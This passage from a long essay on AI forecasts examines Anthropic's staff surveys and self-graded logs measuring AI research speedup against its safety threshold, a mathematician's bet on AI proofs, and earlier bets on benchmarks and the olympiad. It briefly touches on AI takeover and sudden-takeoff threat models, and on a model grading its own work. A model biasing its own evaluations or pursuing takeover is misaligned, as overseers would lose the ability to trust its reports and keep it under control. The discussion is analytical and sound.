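times as fast, or about 1.75 in his rounding. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which staff would reach by working about 5.3 times as fast. If he came to believe in a true fourfold acceleration, Greenblatt wrote, he would expect the full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because the models would have to be much more capable already than he had thought.

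He did not believe it. His own rough guess was that Anthropic's staff were working as if 1.55 times as fast, and he thought that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He was also unsure of the exponent, and considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. His formula gives these results across that range:

| Exponent on staff speed | AI progress if staff are 4 times as fast | AI progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast |
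| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.09 times |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 1.18 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 1.24 times |

If the fourfold figure is literally true, whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on the choice of exponent. The company is well below the threshold in every row if Greenblatt's guess is right.

Anthropic used a more cautious model, whose details it did not publish, and estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt's formula would give that result only with an exponent of about 0.25, which is below his range. With his own exponent, a fortyfold acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast, if the formula still holds for such a large change.

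Anthropic's numbers can be reconciled more simply if the fourfold figure never meant a fourfold acceleration in Greenblatt's sense. His figure of 1.55 is much closer to the gains in value, as opposed to speed, that technical workers reported in METR's survey. The median response in the Opus 4.6 survey of February 2026 was a doubling, but that same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent.

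### How Anthropic explained the faster progress

Anthropic's progress had sped up, so the company could not simply point to a steady trend. It combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index of model capability. When Mythos Preview arrived, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. These interviews are also staff testimony, and researchers may underrate the help they get from a tool they use all day, or may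 want the credit for themselves. But they were describing specific events that someone could check, which is easier than estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

It also argued that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the faster progress could not count against the new model. Greenblatt replied that the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

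Anthropic's follow-up of its employees' success stories is more persuasive. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only positive claims, which biases the exercise because it would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed.

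Outside testers gave the model a machine learning problem with no published solution. It found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those insights. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, much as the staff had complained. The problem also gave quick, clear feedback, which suits AI unusually well.

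Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### What insiders can and cannot judge

Greenblatt was unhappy with how little Anthropic had published about the survey, but he wanted the company to keep asking staff for their views. He thought the views of employees and managers were among the best evidence available about unreleased models. He preferred to hear from people who had thought carefully about the definitions rather than from a representative sample, and ideally wanted an outside organisation to question them.

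Staff were best placed to judge Mythos Preview because they were using it on real projects, with unclear goals and large existing codebases, while outsiders had benchmark scores. The survey is decent evidence that the model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's whole job, since it is hard to believe that only one of 18 people would have noticed if it could. But the same answers would have been about as likely whether the true chance of reaching that point within three months was 20 percent or 2 percent, and distinguishing between those is necessary for a safety assessment.

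The respondents also worked for the same company, so they shared much of their information and outlook. People who are proud of a model may exaggerate how much it helps them, while people who know that crossing a threshold means more work and scrutiny for the company may hesitate to say that it has happened. The high productivity estimates could therefore be too high and the low counts on replacement too low, so neither can be used to correct the other.

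Asking more people does not remove a bias they share. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, apparently the source of the fourfold figure. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Limiting the question to such projects improved it by excluding work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic called the overall claim plausible but still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

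Anthropic published more about the staff's views in its system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz read the results to mean that most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to fully replace an entry-level researcher but did expect it to manage well-defined week-long tasks, and that they were almost evenly split on vague ones. Asking about separate parts of the job is more useful than asking only about replacement, because research could speed up a good deal once AI handles the well-defined tasks.

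### Logs, model ratings and outside assessments

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was publishing other measures alongside its surveys. Favaro and Clark used logs to show that the amount of code each engineer contributed had increased eightfold, though they thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. They also had Claude rate sessions in which employees used Anthropic's coding agent. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

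Ratings like these cover far more work than 18 people can remember, and they don't depend on anyone imagining a week without AI. But Claude is grading its own work, which may bias the ratings. Anthropic looked for this bias in an experiment on research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51 percent of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview.

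Anthropic had picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20 percent of the time. The judge, itself a model, was therefore not just favouring model output, although it could still miss the same things as the models it was judging.

Some models did not need a fresh judgement of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise stated that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Claude Mythos 5. These comparisons save work, but they make any mistake about the strongest model more serious, because the judgements about weaker models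 depend on how that model was assessed.

Anthropic was becoming less sure of its assessments of the strongest models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should request one next time.

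In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both estimates came from ratings by Anthropic's own models rather than a staff survey.

As Greenblatt had warned in April's debate over the fourfold figure, a share of work is not the same as a speedup. If Claude's 26 percent simply freed the same share of staff time, and people used it to do more of everything else, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as high. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and Claude may have done some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. It could also be larger, because the 26 percent excludes Claude's help on work led by people. The estimate's rise from almost nothing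 to a quarter in six months is still striking, even if its level depends heavily on what the raters counted as leading.

METR's outside assessment in October 2026 found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's policy also refers to a doubling, but it counts only acceleration caused by AI, and more staff and computing power also speed up progress. To separate their effects from AI's, METR had to rely on evidence that Anthropic controlled.

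## A mathematician's lost bet and the claims of solved problems

Mathematics is a good field for testing predictions about AI because outsiders can check a proof, whereas they cannot check what Anthropic's staff say about an unreleased model. But a valid proof may not be new or important, and a person may have done much of the work. All of this mattered in a bet that the mathematician Daniel Litt made with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025.

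### The terms of the bet

Litt is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto who works on algebraic geometry and number theory. On March 9, 2025, he started a thread on X mocking inflated predictions about AI. In the discussion that followed, he said that models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview with Litt, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750.

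Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. He would win if the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The AI had to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

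Besiroglu was risking $250 to win $750, so the bet broke even for both sides if AI's chance of success was 250/(250 + 750), or 25 percent. If both were betting purely for the money, Besiroglu put the chance at 25 percent or more and Litt put it at 25 percent or less. New Scientist (2026) reported that Litt had wagered there was "only a 25 per cent chance", but that was the highest estimate consistent with his bet, and his real estimate may have been much lower. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

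Letting one of the bettors act as judge is usually a bad idea, since Litt could have ruled in his own favor regardless of the evidence. But few people can tell whether a number theory paper is good enough for the *Annals*, and Besiroglu evidently trusted him. The arrangement also meant that Litt would lose $750 if he ruled for Besiroglu.

### From "obviously not" to a concession

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a reaction quoted by Willison (2025), Litt asked whether AI was now clearly close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards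 and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles for AI.

He also said that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear, or already had. So he had claimed only that no proof was clearly in sight, which is weaker than claiming that none would come soon.

In January 2026 Litt was still getting limited help from the models. On Epoch AI's podcast he said they were better in some areas, such as optimisation, where he suspected experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of training data. He said they were "just not that good" in his own fields, algebraic geometry and number theory.

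A month later Litt published an essay saying he now expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), which quotes the essay, notes that people generally saw him as a sceptic who pushed back against hype. Litt wrote that he had slowly changed his timelines over the past year. He also described the target a little differently, as papers comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", which is arguably a higher standard than an ordinary *Annals* paper.

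His odds on an AI success had therefore gone from 1:3 or lower to better than 1:1. To move that far, he must have thought the evidence from those 11 months was at least three times more likely if he lost the bet than if he won it. If he had started at a 10 percent chance of an AI success, it would have to be at least nine times more likely.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had produced ten significant results on long-standing problems. Litt conceded the bet within days, more than three years before the deadline. The *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper by an AI, and Litt told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon". He paid because his forecast had changed, so a record of expert predictions should count the concession as a change of mind rather than a bet lost on its terms.

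Litt said he had been wrong about both the timing and how models would come to do mathematics. In early 2025 they already knew more than any mathematician. A person with that much knowledge would have been doing very good research, but the models were not, so he inferred that they lacked some important abilities. Some of these turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths in some areas could make up for human skills they still lacked.

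He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now called "definitely not true". The high-quality work models were doing in August covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. John McCarthy had made a similar mistake about chess, where he expected an intelligent program but the progress came from brute force.

### Solutions that were already in print

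Litt thought many claims about AI mathematics in early 2025 were badly overhyped, and a famous example soon followed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and records which are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

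Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and the "open" label on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but argued that this was valuable in itself.

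Bubeck had a point, because a solution may sit for decades in a paper that never mentions Erdős and uses different terminology. Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed such solutions. The episode showed that GPT-5 could search the literature, but it gave no evidence that the model could solve an open problem.

Weil had relied on a website's label without finding out what it meant. The proofs were correct, so neither a referee looking for errors in them nor a computer check would have exposed his mistake. Only a search of the literature or a question to Bloom could have done so.

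A group of mathematicians designed a test, First Proof, that avoids this problem. It consisted of ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove bigger ones) from papers that members of the group had written but not yet released. AI companies had a week to prove them in February 2026. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said the results were better than he had expected.

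The models could not have looked up the answers. The organisers had fixed the list of problems in advance, so readers could see the failures as well as the successes. When companies announce solved problems, they rarely say how many others the model tried.

### How mathematicians checked the results of 2026

Real solutions to open problems soon followed. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Nature reported that the solution's strategy surprised specialists. Their surprise is useful evidence that the strategy was new, because people who know a problem's literature are likely to recognise a borrowed argument.

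In May, an OpenAI model disproved a better-known conjecture of Erdős, from 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements resembling square grids were about the best possible, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that some arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> such pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. According to material quoted in Hacker News' *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the original proof gave no value for *δ*, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works. Other mathematicians wrote companion remarks explaining the argument, which required them to follow the proof much more closely than they would to confirm that it looks plausible.

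Some results are far easier to check. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. Fortune (2026) called it the latest in a series of AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics. The conjecture holds that if a function is built from polynomials and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials can reverse the function. A counterexample is an explicit list of polynomials, so a computer can calculate the determinant. If two different inputs also give the same output, nothing can reverse the function.

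OpenAI's ten results in August needed a different kind of expert judgement, about whether the problems mattered. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Timothy Gowers, a leading combinatorialist, wrote that one result answered what seemed to be among the most important open questions in group theory. He wrote that another solved a major problem in Ramsey theory, part of his own field, that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

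On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Nobody could suggest that this solution had already appeared in an old journal. The proof was also too long for anyone to read, at about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

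Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean. These questions worked much like the settlement terms of a bet, because Buzzard had written them down before anyone knew which answers would be convenient.

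The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them the day after the release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved this statement. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

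These checks were worthwhile because past bugs in Lean had allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. But the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

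Formal checking has a weak point in the translation between ordinary language and code. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, warned that some formal versions already differed from the English text in ways that readers might miss. The Riemann hypothesis was less vulnerable to this problem because it takes only a few lines to state and experts had examined it long before the proof existed. The danger is greater for a new theorem that depends on many new definitions, where the same AI may have written both versions.

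### The Riemann proof and the terms of the bet

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as important a result as one can imagine in number theory, but it might not have won Besiroglu the bet. The terms required the AI to work autonomously and required a paper. As Torres relates, Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and *Quanta Magazine* described the work as repeated and expert-guided. Alpöge also did not release a paper.

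The AI solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September would have failed to meet the bet's terms for other reasons. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. An OpenAI model proved that they can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The problem is not in number theory, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put the computing cost at $15 million or more, at least 150 times the bet's limit. The solution also built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic disputed who deserved credit for the rest.

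Other results came closer on autonomy. In October, as Torres notes, OpenAI released 377 results, most of which had come from a single prompt.

A strict judge could therefore have kept the bet open even after AI had proved the most famous conjecture in number theory. The terms were a reasonable test of whether AI could replace a number theorist at an affordable price, but they were less suited to measuring how fast AI mathematics was advancing, because the greatest advances came from collaborations and huge computing budgets. Litt conceded early, but his concession reflected that progress better than a literal reading of the terms would have.

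### Eric Schmidt's forecast and Gary Marcus's reply

Some people expected much faster progress than Litt did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the mathematical advances of 2026. Todd dates the forecast to July 2025 and reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, called it "pure fantasy". But Todd does not quote Schmidt or the rest of Marcus's reply, and Schmidt made more than one forecast that month.

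Schmidt made the boldest prediction on the podcast Moonshots (2025), where he said people would likely see "worldclass mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". In a LinkedIn post quoted by Fortune (2025), he said it was reasonable to expect "specialized AI savants in every field within five years".

Schmidt recorded the Moonshots episode on June 5, 2025, so his one-year forecast came due in June 2026, or in mid-July counting from the release. By then AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and passed about half of First Proof. Those results are impressive, but most people expect a "world-class" mathematician to do more than a few kinds of work at a high level, and in August Litt still thought the models covered only a small part of the job. Taken literally, the forecast was probably a little early. The word "savants" describes the models of mid-2026 rather well,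 but the claim about every field has until 2030 to come true.

If Marcus was replying to the one-year forecast, he could argue that it failed on a strict reading. But "pure fantasy" suggests that nothing of the kind was remotely likely, and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis within 18 months of the recording. Schmidt was much closer to the truth. Marcus did not dismiss the results when they came. His *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026) calls the unit distance result "clearly impressive" but adds caveats.

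Schmidt also gave a testable reason. He argued that mathematics and programming use limited languages and need no sensors or data from the outside world, so an AI can keep practising as long as it has electricity. In the same month, Litt listed unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles to AI research in mathematics. The results of 2026 favour Schmidt's view, at least for problems with a definite, checkable answer.

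Even so, one good forecast is only modest evidence that Schmidt is a good forecaster. He is a major investor in AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, and Todd singled him out afterwards because he had been right. When enough people make predictions, some will be right by luck. Under Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis, an anonymous reader celebrated winning a one-penny bet that someone would settle it by the end of 2027.

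### What Litt's expertise was good for

Litt's descriptions of the models have held up well. He said in early 2025 that people were exaggerating what the models could do, and the Erdős affair showed that even OpenAI's own staff did this. In August 2026 he observed that some of the autonomous results had a "last mile" flavour, meaning the AI finished a problem after deep recent work by other people. The same month, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) similarly found that most of the results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques.

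But descriptions like these go out of date quickly. Ten months after Litt said that the models were not that good at number theory, one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His estimate of a couple of decades for high-quality research was too long by a factor of ten or more, if one counts the results of August 2026. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey also expected slower progress, predicting that AI would not solve a problem of that kind until about 2054.

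An expert can know what a model lacks without knowing how long the gap will last. Litt's knowledge of mathematics helped him see that a model could not plan a research project, but it gave him little information about how fast the companies were improving their training methods, or whether a model would need to plan like a mathematician at all. His own account suggests that he estimated how long the gap would last from how long a human would take to learn the missing skills.

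Some mathematicians made better predictions. In 2023 Terence Tao predicted that AI could become a reliable coauthor in research by 2026, and The Decoder judged that the prediction had proved accurate. He had the date about right, but "reliable" may be generous, given that he said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that there was "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

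Litt's change of mind was good evidence for people who could not judge the mathematics themselves. He knew the field, had publicly bet the other way and stood to lose money and some pride. Like Andrej Karpathy's reversal on coding agents, his statement would have been unlikely if nothing had changed. Selection makes the evidence somewhat weaker, because sceptics who change their minds get more news coverage than those who don't.

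The February essay was stronger evidence than Litt's concession in August. It appeared three months before the unit distance result, and in April Quanta Magazine still wrote that no single new AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. By August OpenAI had published its ten solutions, and readers who had already taken them into account had little reason to change their estimates again because Litt had changed his.

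## The 2022 bets on benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

Tamay Besiroglu won his bet with Daniel Litt by expecting fast progress, but three years earlier he had bet on slow progress and lost. On April 9, 2022, he and Matthew Barnett, who also studies trends in AI, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might be close. Their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a LessWrong post that put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30 percent.

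### Seven milestones, of which two were enough

Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. Opponents could choose an even-money bet ending on January 1, 2026, or one ending on January 1, 2030, at 3-to-1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Outcome by January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80 percent in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | The trend pointed to 90 percent within a few years | GPT-4 averaged 86 percent in 2023, but nobody ruled on every subject |
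| One training run using 10<sup>30</sup> operations or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | The trend was easily fast enough | No ruling |
| Over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems were routine | Reached, though people disputed whether models had seen the problems |
| Over 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first try | The test accepted some incorrect programs | No ruling |
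| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had probably overestimated the difficulty | Reached in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at about human speed | He still thought he was right | No sign of it |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many human drivers do that well | No sign of it |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even money on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore needed only a 25 percent chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett immediately said that he would probably lose that bet but had taken it because the odds were good enough.

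Some readers objected that these odds did not contradict the post, since someone who gives AGI a 30 percent chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that needs a 75 percent chance of winning. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than AGI. His reply seems right, but it also means the bet was a poor test of the post, because AI could reach two milestones while AGI was still decades away.

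### The trend that Barnett did not check

In June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored just over 50 percent on MATH. The previous best score that Barnett knew of was 6.9 percent. He downloaded the problems, which he had previously judged from other people's descriptions and selected examples, and found that some were simple enough for ordinary calculation software to solve. He also noticed that the 6.9 percent had come from GPT-2, a small model that was already old. He then lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030, mostly because he now thought MATH was relatively easy.

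By November he expected to lose. He went through the milestones again and wrote that he was "quite shocked" by his poor reasoning on almost every one. In a comment on the play-money Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he added that he had not realised past trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

A commenter under the offer gave MMLU scores of 32 percent for GPT-2 (2019) and 54 percent for GPT-3 (2020), both OpenAI models, after extra training for this kind of test. That is a gain of 22 points in about 15 months, or 17.6 points a year. Going from 54 percent in mid-2020 to 80 percent by January 2026 required only 26 points in five and a half years, or 4.7 points a year. Progress could therefore have slowed to little more than a quarter of its earlier pace and still reached 80 percent, and newer models had already gained some of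 those points by April 2022.

Anyone betting against this milestone needed a reason to expect a sharp slowdown, and Barnett did not have one, although two scores make only a crude trend and scoring 80 percent in every subject is harder than averaging 80 percent. He even had the wrong baseline, believing that random guessing would score 20 percent when it scores 25.

The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months. From the offer to the first deadline, that trend gives seven and a half doublings, or an increase of about 180 times. If computing also got 30 percent cheaper each year, the rate the bet's terms allowed for adjusting older runs, the cost would rise about 48 times. A run that cost $21 million in April 2022 would then have a billion-dollar successor by the deadline. (The alternative target of 10<sup>30</sup> operations was far more demanding.)

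Extrapolation would not have helped with MATH, because there was only one score, 6.9 percent, to extrapolate from. Barnett would have had to read the problems or ask how a larger model would do.

He and Besiroglu had also given themselves a hard condition to meet. Suppose each of the seven milestones had only a 25 percent chance of happening, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at most one is

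0.75<sup>7</sup> + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75<sup>6</sup> = 0.44,

so they would probably lose even though every single milestone was unlikely. In reality, the milestones were not independent, since a general slowdown in AI would have delayed most of them together, and that made the bet somewhat safer than this calculation suggests.

Barnett conceded both bets on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23. Like Litt, they conceded because they had changed their minds, before the bets had been decided. Nobody had yet clearly shown that AI had reached two milestones, but Barnett thought that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. They would most likely have lost the 2026 bet anyway, given the later results on MATH and at the olympiad.

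Barnett already expected faster progress before he lost the bet, and had explained why in *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022. After seeing ChatGPT, he thought long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle for language models than he had believed. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training. His median date for AI that transforms the world moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. The bet was almost entirely about tests, and he still saw a large gap between doing well on tests and changing the economy.

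### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

Barnett and Besiroglu had taken their olympiad milestone from a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. Christiano had long disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually and to transform the economy before it becomes powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky thinks AI could reach that point suddenly, with little sign in the economy beforehand.

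In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they could test soon, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his probability as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent. They staked their reputations but no money.

The AI had to exist before the contest, work within the human time limit of 4.5 hours a day, and solve enough problems completely to earn gold. Christiano later stated further rules on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A company could grade its own answers if the grades looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had referred to the ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas his own 8 percent probability was for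 an AI built before the July 2025 contest. They had left this difference unresolved for more than three years.

In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard. Christiano had said in advance that he would give Yudkowsky no credit for a silver, because he considered it much more likely than a gold. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on that year's similar American contest.

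OpenAI announced a gold-level result on July 19, 2025. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that an experimental language model had written its proofs in ordinary language in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold standard, with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

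The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 0.16/0.08, or 2. On this evidence alone, a reader who had thought the two equally good forecasters should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the better one at about 67 percent. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the reader's chance that Christiano is the better forecaster would have risen from 50 to 52 percent. Christiano expressed these ratios in bits, their base-2 logarithms, as one bit for Yudkowsky if there was a gold or an eighth of a bit for himself if there wasn't.

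Yudkowsky won the comparison, but he too had thought a gold unlikely. In early trading on Manifold the probability fell from 58 to 40 percent, and someone who simply accepted the lower figure would have gained a ratio of 2.5 over Yudkowsky and 5 over Christiano. (Superforecasters, whose record comes later, gave even lower odds than Christiano.)

### Gradual or sudden progress

The gold medal is very weak evidence about whether AI will take over suddenly. Christiano wrote before the result that the forecast was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had worked on AI for proving theorems, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. Solving four problems in 2024 and five in 2025 is also quite compatible with gradual progress that is faster than Christiano expected.

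He had nevertheless said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. The first seems reasonable, but the second is harder to justify from one contest. He was, however, thinking of a world in which clever engineering produces abrupt gains that one would not predict from steady increases in scale.

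A better test would be whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought this more likely if Christiano was right, and Christiano was willing to bet on it. But he saw no satisfying way to pay Yudkowsky, who would be sure of winning only when the end of the world was close.

Christiano was more accurate about what an olympiad gold would mean. In a 2023 comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a separate wager, he wrote that the olympiad was significantly easier than research but "just not very far away" from the work scientists do. Other commenters thought research required quite different abilities. OpenAI's ten research results came about a year after the gold medal, which supports his view, at least in mathematics.

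### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023, Barnett bet on fast AI progress against Bryan Caplan, an economist who had won all 24 of his previously settled bets. Caplan had given ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics after Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D.

Caplan's second reason for doubt, given in *AI Bet!* (2023), was that he thought at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He and Barnett each bet $500 on whether, by January 30, 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice could get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. An A− would count. Caplan would grade the exams, and Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok, who could replace an unfair exam.

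Barnett thought even the D was impressive because he compared it with what computers could do before, whereas Caplan compared it with a good student's result. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, a computer usually could not produce a coherent answer to such a question.

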